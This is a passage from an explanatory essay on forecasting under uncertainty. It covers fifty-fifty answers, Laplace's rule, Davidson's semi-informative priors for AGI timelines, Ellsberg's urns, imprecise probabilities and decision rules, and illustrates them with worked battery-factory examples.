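When the assessment used only words, the median estimate was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". The assessment predicted that *half* of the civilians would survive or die, which may have prompted some people to answer 50, but the versions with numbers also used the word "half" and produced few 50s. Participants answered on a slider from 0 to 100, so an explicit scale does not prevent the problem when people have no number to place on it. Those who answered 50 were about as numerate as the rest, contrary to the earlier studies.

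For a planner, this means asking the expert for a number on a visible scale and passing that number on. If an adviser replaces 70% with "likely" in the board's briefing, some directors will read the word as even odds.

### Missing knowledge and chance

Even when people mean their 50%, it can reflect missing knowledge, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, or chance, which they call aleatory uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, illustrate both with President Obama's decision to raid the compound where Osama bin Laden was thought to be living. Obama later put the odds that bin Laden was there at 55 to 45. That uncertainty was epistemic, since bin Laden was either in the compound or not, and better intelligence could have settled it. Whether the raid would succeed depended partly on chance. If the same team had flown the same mission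 several times, equipment would have failed on some nights and worked on others.

A probability of 50% can reflect either known odds or ignorance. Suppose an urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, so the chance of drawing red is 50%. A second urn contains 100 balls, all red or black, in unknown proportions. A person with no reason to favour either colour would also put the chance of drawing red from this urn at 50%, by the principle of indifference.

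Evidence affects the two figures differently. If someone draws a red ball from each urn and puts it back, the chance that the next ball is red stays at 50% for the first urn. For the second it rises to 67%, assuming every mixture was equally likely at the start, because a red ball suggests that the urn contains more red. Most people also prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to pick.

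Forecasts of technology usually mix ignorance with chance. Nobody knows yet whether a particular fusion reactor design can work, but that is a fact of physics that an experiment may reveal. Whether an earthquake damages the construction site is closer to chance. A planner can fund experiments to reduce the first uncertainty but can only prepare for the second. People tend to say "I'm 50% sure" about gaps in their knowledge and "there's a 50% chance" about luck, so a forecaster's wording can hint at which kind of uncertainty they mean.

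As people feel less knowledgeable, their stated probabilities move towards one half if there are two possible outcomes, and towards one third if there are three. A person who knows nothing may therefore sincerely believe the chance is 50%. This becomes a problem when a planner treats that answer as if it were based on evidence, or averages it with the answers of people who know more.

### Correcting a group's answers

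*What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) offers two ways to adjust the results of surveys that have already used open-ended questions. Both estimate how many people would have said 50 on a numerical scale, then redistribute the excess 50s. The team checked the methods on its own earlier data and then applied them to expert judgments about groundwater pollution, so it did not assume that specialists avoid overusing 50.

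Suppose 100 people answer an open-ended question about the chance of a breakthrough, and 40 say 50 percent, 18 say 40 percent and 12 say 60 percent. A smooth curve through the neighbouring answers would put about 15 people at 50 percent, so the excess is about 25 people.

| Answer | People, as collected | People, without the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 8 |
| 20% | 8 | 8 |
| 30% | 14 | 14 |
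| 40% | 18 | 18 |
| 50% | 40 | 15 |
| 60% | 12 | 12 |
| **Mean** | **41%** | **38%** |
| **Median** | **50%** | **40%** |

The mean falls by only 3 points because the other answers average 35%, which is not far from 50%. The median falls by 10 points. Anyone who saw only the original median would think the group considered the breakthrough as likely as not, but 48 of the 75 people who seem to have meant their answers put the chance below 50%.

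A planner could also spread the 25 answers across the scale instead of leaving them out. Earlier comparisons suggested that people who use 50 to mean "I don't know" may choose any number when they see a scale. If the 25 answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, they still average 50%, so the group's mean stays at 41%, but its median still falls to 40%. A survey with a visible scale would have found roughly these results. But the 25 answers are noise whatever their values, so a planner who wants the group's best estimate should leave them out.

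A better scale can also change the answers in ways this correction misses. In the Dutch experiment, the average stated chance of getting heart disease within five years was 14.5% among people who typed a number and 17.6% among those who used the line. Fewer 50s should have lowered the average, but the line also discouraged answers of 0%, which probably explains the higher average.

None of these studies measured the excess in a survey about AI, so they don't show how much it distorts AI timelines. A false 50% can arise when a question fixes the year and asks for a probability, but not when it fixes the probability at 50% and asks for a year. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for high-level machine intelligence within 40 years was 50%. Many respondents answering 50% without estimating a probability might produce that median, but so might real uncertainty. Anyone with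 the individual answers could start to distinguish the two by comparing the number of 50s with the numbers of 40s and 60s.

### Asking one person what she means

The correction works only for groups, because it doesn't show which 15 of the 40 people meant what they said. A planner with a single forecaster can ask what the forecaster meant. In 2008, the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, did this with people who had given a 50% chance that share prices would rise. It asked whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or were just unsure of the chances.

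This question is easy to ask, but the answer can be hard to interpret. In the Dutch experiment, even the more numerate respondents chose "no one can know the chances" to explain about half of their answers, including many that were not 50. Someone can say that and still have a useful estimate. Further questions can show whether the number reflects a forecast.

Suppose an engineer gives a 50% chance that a new kind of battery will be on sale by 2035. The planner could then ask for the chance that it will *not* be on sale by then. The answer should be 50%, but someone with no idea will probably also say 50%, so the planner learns little unless the two answers conflict. A conflict is more likely to show up if the planner waits a while before asking the second question and words it differently.

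Splitting the event into parts is more demanding. The battery might need to survive enough charging cycles in the laboratory, then become cheap enough to manufacture, then find a buyer. If the engineer gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For the total to be 50% with equal chances at each step, each would need to be about 79%. She now has to revise either the parts or the total, and her reasons for her choice are worth hearing.

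The planner can also ask about 2030 and 2040. Someone who means 50% for 2035 should normally give a lower figure for 2030 and a higher one for 2040. If she says "fifty-fifty" for all three, she probably has no view about the timing, though she could mean 50% each time if the breakthrough depends entirely on one event before 2030, such as a court ruling on a patent.

The planner can test whether she would act on her number by offering her a bet. He will pay her $60 if she agrees to pay him $100 should the battery be on sale by 2035. If she means 50%, she should accept, because she would expect to pay out only $50. On another day, he offers her $60 to take the opposite bet, which she should also accept. If she refuses both, she trusts her 50% less than she would trust the odds of a coin toss. This doesn't prove that the number is meaningless, since people generally dislike betting on things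 they know little about, and she may suspect that the planner knows something she does not.

Finally, the planner can ask what evidence would change the engineer's estimate, and by how much. An engineer with a forecast might say she would drop to 25% if no pilot factory were running by 2030. If she can't think of any such evidence, the planner should ask why. Someone forecasting a coin toss could explain that the coin's symmetry makes the odds even, but few technologies are like that, and an engineer without such an explanation probably doesn't have a forecast.

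Asking people for a range is not a fully reliable way to tell whether their "fifty-fifty" means "I don't know." In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, a quarter of the people who answered 50 after reading only words gave the same figure for the lowest and highest probability the analyst could have meant, compared with only 3.7% of the others. A range from 50% to 50% may therefore come from someone who is not thinking in numbers at all, rather than from someone with a very precise estimate.

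## Choosing a starting probability without a track record

Even if an engineer sincerely believes her 50% estimate and would bet on it, a planner may wonder where it came from. It came partly from evidence, such as laboratory results, and partly from her prior, the probability she held before she looked at that evidence. Forecasters often state neither a prior nor a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. An estimate presented this way may be called prior-free, but it still depends on a prior that nobody has written down.

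### How a prior and evidence combine

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a company opens a pilot factory for a new kind of battery. Two engineers agree that this news is four times more likely if the battery will be on sale by 2035 than if it won't. The first engineer started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by four gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%. The second started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and ends at 4 to 1, or 80%. Although they interpret the news the same way, they finish 49 percentage points apart because they started with different probabilities.

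The calculation also works backwards. If a third engineer says 50% after the same news and accepts the same ratio, she must have started at odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. She may never have thought about that starting probability, but her answer depends on it. If 20% seems too high to her, she has to lower her 50% or argue for a larger ratio.

Only the likelihood ratio does not depend on the prior. A planner who trusts an engineer's knowledge of batteries but not her prior should therefore ask her for the ratio and apply it to his own prior. The ratio is still a judgment, because she has to estimate how often companies open pilot factories for batteries that never go on sale.

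### Treating every possibility alike

The principle of indifference assigns the same starting probability to every possibility when no evidence favours one over another. This works well for dice. Norton explains in *Problems for Probability* that people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them hard, so there is a physical reason for the equal chances. A technology has no such symmetry, and the answer depends on how someone lists the possibilities. If the list is that a new battery arrives or doesn't, each possibility gets 1/2. If the list is a lithium battery, a sodium battery or neither, each gets 1/3, and the chance of a new battery rises to 2/3.

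The same problem arises with quantities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and asked for the chance that a cube's edge is 1 cm or less. The answer is 1/2 if we treat all lengths as equally likely, but 1/8 if we treat all volumes as equally likely, because a 1 cm cube has one-eighth the volume of a 2 cm cube. Van Fraassen published the puzzle in 1989 and based it on an older one by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, as Reiff (2025) notes in *The Cube Factory Paradox*.

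Bertrand's best-known example is the chance that a line drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The chance is 1/3 if the line's two ends are random points on the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle.

Forecasts of dates have the same problem. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is equally likely in each of the next 100 years gives it a 10% chance within ten years. Someone who thinks every yearly rate of success from 0% to 100% is equally likely gives it 91%. Both could say they had no information and treated every possibility alike.

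Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, concludes that nobody has resolved the paradox and that "we can't get numerical probabilities out of nothing." One statistician disagrees in a blog post titled *All Of The Supposed Paradoxes About The Principle Of Indifference Are Bogus*. Even if he is right, a forecaster still has to choose whether to apply the principle to years or to rates, and ignorance alone is no basis for that choice.

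### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace chose rates. Suppose each year has the same unknown chance p of success, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same formula, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by the chance of n failures in a row, 1/(n + 1), gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance that n failures are followed by another the next year. The chance of success that year is therefore 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one success over the next m years is m/(n + m + 1).

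Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He counted about 1.8 million days in five thousand years of history and, as Norton recounts, expressed the result as a bet that the sun would rise the next day.

For AI, the usual starting point is 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/72 chance that it arrives in the next year and a 20/91 chance, or about 22%, that it arrives in the next 20. The yearly chance falls with each failure because every failed year is evidence that p is small, whereas a radium atom's yearly chance of decaying stays constant. The rule gives a 50% chance of AGI only over the next 71 years.

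The rule's first estimate is too high. With no failures yet, it gives 1/2, so in 1956 it would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives other examples in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*. The rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first full year in which two countries had the bomb, and a 50% chance that the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, would collapse in its first year. Later estimates are also too high, because past failures are the only evidence that lowers them.

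The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If the decade is one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1/3. If each year is a trial, it is 10/21, or 48%. They propose a formula that doesn't depend on the unit of time: after T years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next t years is t/(T + t). For AGI the formula makes little difference, giving 20/90 instead of 20/91. It also doesn't correct the early optimism, and Sevilla and Erdil warn against relying on it when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

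Measuring effort by something other than time changes the estimate more. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given that it had not arrived by 2020. Laplace's rule gives 20% if each year is a trial. A trial could instead be a doubling of the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Davidson's figures imply about 59 doublings between 1956 and 2020, and another 11 by 2036 if the largest training run then costs $100 million, or 21 if it costs $100 billion. The rule gives 15% with 11 more doublings and 26% with 21. If each year of work by a single researcher is a trial, it gives 71%.

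### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's mathematics but replaced its built-in assumptions with four inputs that a forecaster has to choose and defend. He called this approach semi-informative because it uses some general knowledge about research projects but nothing about how AI works or how close AI is to the goal. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

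| Input | Laplace's rule | Davidson's preferred values |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first trial succeeds | 1/2 | 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle |
| Virtual successes | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Start of serious effort | 1956 | Mostly 1956, with some weight on later dates |
| Definition of a trial | One year | One year, 1% more total research, or 1% more computing power |

If the first trial has a chance of 1/N, then after n failures the next trial has a chance of

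1/(N + n/v)

where v is the number of virtual successes, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds to the first guess. Suppose the guess is 1/100 and 50 years then pass without success. With v = 0.1 the yearly chance drops to 1/600, with v = 1 to 1/150, and with v = 10 only to 1/105. Davidson thought the first drop far too large and the last too small.

With v = 1, the chance of success in the next m trials is m/(N − 1 + n + m). For 70 failed years and the next 20, this gives:

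| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 22% |
| 1/50 | 14% |
| 1/100 | 11% |
| 1/300 | 5% |
| 1/1,000 | 2% |

Davidson calculated about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 by starting from 1/300 and counting years as trials. Counting research effort instead gave 8%, and counting computing power gave 15%. These estimates were higher because both inputs were growing fast, so each year contained more trials.

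To combine these versions, he gave each a starting weight and adjusted the weights using Bayes' rule. If one version had given a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 and another 25%, equal starting weights would become two to one in favour of the first. He also reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimate for 2036 was 8%, and other inputs he considered plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

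Researchers' long failure to build AGI is weak evidence that it is far away. In the central case, 64 years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone who gives a figure near 1% must have thought AGI extremely hard before the research began, and should defend that belief instead of pointing to the failures.

### Objections to the model

A reader of Epoch AI's 2022 visual guide, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, called the approach useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson can partly avoid this problem by basing the first-year chance on the chance of success over a long period. A first-year chance of 1/300, for example, corresponds to a 25% chance in the first 100 years. A forecaster who used months instead of years would choose a smaller first chance and get nearly the same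 answer, but would still have to justify the 25%.

A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that the trials are not independent, because technology improves and later attempts should have a better chance. Davidson had already tested versions in which researchers must complete several separate parts before AGI is possible, so the yearly chance starts near zero, rises and later declines. With the chance over the first 100 years held fixed, requiring two parts raised his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%. The objection is therefore correct about the early years but changes the later answer by less than a factor of two. This assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how many parts remain. Someone who knew that ninety of the hundred were unfinished would give a much lower figure.

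The most serious limitation of Davidson's model, and one he chose, is that it ignores how close AI has come to AGI. It accounts for whether AGI has arrived and how much effort has gone into it. He calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, mainly because eleven years would remain instead of sixteen. By his definition, 2025 did end without AGI. The model alone therefore gives AGI by 2036 a lower probability than it did in 2021, even though AI has improved enormously since then.

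That progress has to enter through the likelihood ratio. To get from 4.6% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence about 21 times likelier if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. Starting from Davidson's low figure of 1%, the ratio would have to be 99, and from his high figure of 18% it would have to be 4.6. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons is an obvious candidate, but people disagree about how much it counts for. If progress on tasks that a computer can check would look much the same in a world where AGI is still forty years away, the ratio is close to one. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now put their central estimates in the 2030s. A forecaster who accepts those dates and Davidson's prior is treating recent progress as very strong evidence, and should be able to say why. (Many do so by extending trends.)

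### Which past events are similar

Davidson's starting value of 1/300 depends on which past efforts he compared with AGI. Every event belongs to many classes, and their base rates differ. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Davidson used four classes:

| Reference class | Evidence | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious science is trying to build | 11 successes, taking a median of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) |
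| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Yearly rate at which mathematicians resolved them | About 1/170 |
| Major technologies under development in 2020 | Ten attempts, with less than half a success expected per decade | Below 1/100 |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considered them the least informative because proving a theorem is unlike building AGI. The ambitious technologies are the closest match, but he listed only successes, so the median of 75 years leaves out every project that has not yet succeeded. He tried to allow for this in the cautious figure, and he described all four arguments as fairly weak.

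Choosing a start date for the effort raises the same problem. If AGI belongs with all attempts to automate human work, the count of failed years could start in 5000 BC. After just over 7,000 such years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2%, whether the first-year chance was 1/50 or 1/1,000. But technology advanced far less in a Bronze Age year than it does in a year today. When Davidson weighted the years by technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and a first-year chance of 1/300 gave about a 3% chance by 2036.

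Because no formula can identify the right reference class, Davidson uses several, gives more weight to those that most resemble the project, and treats the result as a rough guide. For a battery, a planner can use earlier battery chemistries, other products from the same laboratory, and other technologies at the same stage of development. The choice of class hardly matters if the three base rates are 10%, 15% and 20%, but if they are 5%, 30% and 70%, an average would hide that the planner doesn't yet know what kind of project it is.

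### Anchoring on published numbers

People who lack a base rate often start from a number they have read. Their estimate then stays close to that number, even if it is irrelevant, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

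A published AI timeline is a relevant starting point, but people can keep repeating it after it goes out of date. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites two surveys of AI experts with median dates of 2061 and 2060, and warns that results only a few years old may no longer hold. By then the median in the AI Impacts survey had already moved to 2047. Someone who remembered "around 2060" and adjusted a little for recent news would probably still have picked a later date than the experts did.

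An earlier forecast can anchor even a formal model's output. Davidson chose 2036 so that readers could compare his answer with a 2016 forecast by Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, who had given transformative AI more than a 10% chance within 20 years. Davidson also sometimes used his sense of a reasonable final probability to limit the inputs. Checking whether a model's output is reasonable is good practice, but if Davidson's sense of what was reasonable came partly from Karnofsky's figure, the output doesn't independently support that figure. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to write down a prior, with reasons, before looking at anyone else's.

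### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a planner gives a breakthrough a 10% chance and then hears five experts say that it is near. He judges that each expert is twice as likely to say this if the breakthrough is near than if it is not. If the five reached their views independently, he can double the odds five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, or 78%. If four of them copied the fifth, he has heard only one opinion, and the odds should rise only to 2:9, or 18%.

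Real experts are somewhere in between, since they read the same papers and one another's forecasts. One forecaster, commenting on the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, says he usually gives probabilities close to his own view, before adjusting for other people's, to avoid "deference cascades". He says he can't fully separate the two, because conversations with others shaped his own view. Adjusting makes his forecast a little wider and its median a little later. A planner can ask each expert for both figures and for the names of the people whose forecasts influenced them. If all five name the same person, the planner should read that person's argument and count the five forecasts as little more than one.

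Double counting can also happen within one person's calculation. Davidson's estimates rise when he counts trials in computing power, because computing power has grown quickly. If a forecaster has already chosen a high first-year chance because she expects that growth, she counts it twice by using his method. A planner makes the same mistake if he raises his prior because of a laboratory result and then multiplies by an expert's ratio that already reflects that result.

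### Whether to give a number at all

The best argument for giving these estimates is that planners can't avoid them. Grace points out that policy decisions are already bets on guesses about the future, so if no one states a guess, the decision rests on the unacknowledged guess of whoever makes it. A government that spends nothing on preparing for AGI is acting as if the chance were low or preparation useless. Writing down a prior and a ratio lets other people find the step they disagree with. It can also expose bad arguments. Davidson's model, for example, shows the flaw in claiming that decades of failure make success very unlikely.

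The best argument against such priors is that nobody has shown they work. Davidson suggested listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking how well his method would have predicted them, but he left that test for future work. No AGI forecast has reached its target date yet. Reasonable choices of inputs gave him probabilities from 1% to 18%, and readers who see "8%" in a briefing may mistake it for a measurement. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of optimizing around a single figure. They note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

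Without a track record, planners have good reason to distrust an exact figure, but they still need an estimate. A defence ministry that can fund plans for only two of ten scenarios can't choose sensibly without some view of which are more likely. It can check whether its choice would be the same at a probability of 1% and at 18%. If so, the dispute over the starting probability doesn't matter for that decision. If not, a single figure of 8% would hide the disagreement the ministry needs to examine, and it may do better with a range of probabilities.

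## Using a range of probabilities instead of one number

Some philosophers and statisticians think that weak evidence calls for a range of probabilities, such as 20% to 80%, which they call an imprecise probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects the view but gives a good example of its appeal. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? There is no base rate or symmetry to rely on, and 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%. Giving a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest. More time or computing power would not help, because the three objects would still be the only evidence. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, concludes that people with evidence like this should "refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all."

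A range of 20% to 80% is different from a 50% estimate, although 50% is its midpoint. Someone with a 50% estimate would consider $50 the fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if a breakthrough arrives. Someone with the range would buy the ticket below $20 and sell it above $80, but has no settled view about the prices in between.

### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urns

In 1921, the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Economists still call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. Knight thought numerical probabilities did not apply when people had no record of frequencies, could not calculate the odds, or faced a unique event or a one-time decision. Most breakthroughs fit that description.

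Later theorists replied that people's bets reveal their probabilities even for unique events. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* challenged this with a choice between two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. For a $100 prize, most people he asked preferred to bet on red from the known urn, which suggests that they considered red less than 50% likely in the unknown one. But they also preferred the known urn when betting on black, and the two colours cannot both be less than 50% likely when every ball is either red or black.

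In his other example, a single urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

| Winning colours | Chance of winning $100 |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People often prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. The first choice suggests that they think red is likelier than black, and the second suggests the opposite, so no single set of probabilities explains both. Ranges of probabilities explain both, because each time people choose the bet whose chance they know over the one whose chance they don't.

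Ellsberg questioned people informally, though he cites a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman with similar results. He was more impressed that many thoughtful people, including Leonard Savage, kept their choices after he showed them that they were breaking Savage's axioms of rational choice. Ellsberg called the missing factor ambiguity, which is high when information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. He expected to find it in research and development.

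### Getting a range from an expert

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests asking experts to separately rate the strength of the evidence for and against an event. Its example is a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. An estimate based only on the visible sides would be 1/3.

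The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures how much the expert doesn't know, which a single probability doesn't show. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. If neither has evidence against it and the remaining 85% and 80% represent what they don't know, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the remaining 85% and 80% are instead evidence against a catastrophe, one standard method of combining them gives only 4%.

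Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, especially when experts disagree. Experts also have less practice at giving them. A planner can still benefit from asking his two questions without adopting the mathematics, because the answers show whether "50%" reflects strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence.

### Three decision rules that disagree

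Suppose a company estimates a 20% to 80% chance that a new kind of battery will be on sale by 2035. It can build a full factory, a pilot factory or nothing. The table shows each plan's profit or loss in millions of dollars, followed by its expected value, which is the average of the two results weighted by their probabilities.

| Plan | Battery on sale | Battery not on sale | Expected value at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
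|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full factory | +60 | −50 | −28 | +5 | +38 |
| Pilot factory | +27 | −28 | −17 | −0.5 | +16 |
| No factory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner who used the midpoint, 50%, would build the full factory. Someone who keeps the whole range needs another rule.

Under the worst-case expected value rule, the planner finds each plan's lowest expected value across the range of probabilities and chooses the plan whose lowest value is highest. The lowest values are −28, −17 and 0, so she builds nothing.

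Under minimax regret, she asks how far each plan could fall short of the best plan at the same probability. Building nothing falls 38 short at 80%, and the full factory falls 28 short at 20%. The pilot factory falls 17 short at 20% and 22 short at 80%. Its largest shortfall, 22, is the smallest of the three, so she builds the pilot factory.

A more permissive rule, which Elga traces to the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows any plan that is best under at least one probability in the range. (Levi adds conditions that depend on the planner's values.) The full factory is best above about 45%, and building nothing is best below that. She may therefore choose either, but not the pilot factory, which is never best.

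Each rule has a drawback. Worst-case expected value gives little weight to good outcomes. The planner would still refuse the full factory if success were worth $190 million, because at a 20% chance of success, its expected value would be −$2 million.

With minimax regret, an option she would reject can change her choice. Suppose the pilot factory is unavailable. She prefers the full factory because its largest regret is $28 million, compared with $38 million for building nothing. A customer then offers her a contract for older batteries that would earn $30 million if the new battery doesn't arrive and lose $60 million if it does. If the new battery has a 20% chance of arriving, the contract is worth $12 million, which raises the full factory's largest regret to $40 million. She now prefers to build nothing, which still has a largest regret of $38 million. She wouldn't sign the contract, because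 its largest regret is $80 million.

The permissive rule avoids both problems but often leaves her without an answer.

The choice of rule matters only when the range includes probabilities on both sides of 45%. If new evidence raised the low end of the company's range to 50%, all three rules would favour the full factory. Finding such evidence may be easier than settling which rule is correct.

### Elga's two bets

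Elga argues that no rule for making decisions with a range of probabilities is acceptable, so a perfectly rational person would always have a single probability, though two rational people could have different ones. He imagines someone who cares only about money and is offered two bets in a row on whether it will rain. She knows in advance that she will be offered both and that her opinion about the rain won't change.

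| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Rejecting both bets is a mistake, because taking both guarantees $5. Someone with a single probability would never reject both, since bet A is worth taking below 60% and bet B above 40%. But with a range of 20% to 80%, each bet has an expected value between −$5 and +$10, so under the permissive rule she may reject A and then B.

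Elga considers several ways to prevent this. The bettor could bet according to the midpoint of her range, but if the evidence is too weak to fix an exact probability, he thinks it is also too weak to fix exact betting odds. She could narrow her range to 60%–80% after rejecting A, but she would become more confident of rain without learning anything about the weather. Or she could plan to accept B if she rejects A. Elga objects that when she is offered B, its possible payoffs and her opinion about rain are the same whether or not she was offered A, so the earlier offer should make no difference.

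Some philosophers reject that last step because they think it is rational to keep to a plan, since people who do so end up better off. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about how a rational person makes a series of decisions, and that someone with a range of probabilities can make such decisions sensibly. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga did not establish his conclusion.

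In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his argument fails against worst-case expected value if the person thinks ahead. She can see that if she accepts A, she will also accept B and be guaranteed $5, and that if she rejects A, she will also reject B and get nothing, so she accepts A.

Companies can still make the mistake Elga describes. Suppose one committee reviews an investment that pays off if the battery arrives, and another reviews one that pays off if it doesn't. If both committees are cautious and neither knows about the other's investment, they may reject both, even though making both would guarantee a profit. A company that uses ranges should therefore review related decisions together.

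### Why a wide range can stay wide

A range of probabilities can stay wide even as evidence arrives. To update a range, a planner applies Bayes' rule to every probability in it. Suppose the range for the battery is 20% to 80%, and a company opens a pilot factory, which has a likelihood ratio of four. The low end rises from odds of 1 to 4 to even odds, or 50%. The high end rises from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or 94%. The odds at the top are still 16 times the odds at the bottom, because the news multiplied both by four.

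Evidence can narrow a range of probabilities by pushing both ends close to 0% or both close to 100%, but it can also widen the range in percentage points. Davidson's model gave a 1% to 18% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on the inputs. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21, enough to raise his updated central estimate to 50%, would change that range to 17.5% to 82%. If experts also disagree about the ratio, the range widens further.

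Repeated trials help only if the planner is willing to discard unlikely possibilities. Drawing one red ball and one black from Ellsberg's unknown urn rules out only the all-red and all-black mixtures, so the share of red could still be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Ellsberg found that people still preferred the known urn after a sample like this, though slightly less strongly. If someone makes ten draws, replacing the ball each time, an urn with only five red balls in 100 would produce five reds about once in 16,000 attempts. It seems safe to discard that mixture after seeing such a result, but the planner still has to choose how improbable a result must be to justify discarding a mixture. A battery company can narrow its range this way by testing hundreds of prototype cells, but this won't work for the invention of AGI, which nobody can repeat.

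Evidence can turn a precise probability into a range, an effect called dilation. Suppose a planner puts the chance that a prototype passed a test at 20% to 80%, and a colleague tosses a fair coin. A technician who knows both results tells the planner that either the coin landed heads and the prototype passed, or it landed tails and the prototype failed. Heads is now as likely as a pass, so its probability has gone from 50% to a range of 20% to 80%. The range would be the same if the technician had instead said that heads went with a failure and tails with a pass.

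This can make information harmful to someone who uses worst-case expected value. Before hearing from the technician, the planner would accept a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails, because its expected value is $2.50. After either statement, its worst-case expected value is −$5, so he would refuse it. He would therefore pay up to $2.50 to avoid hearing from the technician. Elga mentions this willingness to pay to avoid relevant information as an awkward consequence of the rule, even though the rule avoids the problem raised by his two bets.

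### Robust decision making

A planner can also wait until the end of the analysis to consider probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision making, which planners use to find a plan that does acceptably well across many possible futures. Analysts often run a computer model through thousands of futures, but six are enough to show how the method works.

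The company first lists its plans, which initially are a full factory or no factory. It then lists the main uncertainties, which are when the battery will arrive and how much demand there will be. Next, it calculates how each plan would do under every combination of arrival time and demand. The results below are in millions of dollars, and the company adds the last column later.

| Battery arrives | Demand | Full factory now | No factory | Buy site now, build after a test |
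|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | High | +80 | 0 | +60 |
| 2030 | Low | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2035 | High | +40 | 0 | +30 |
| 2035 | Low | −20 | 0 | −10 |
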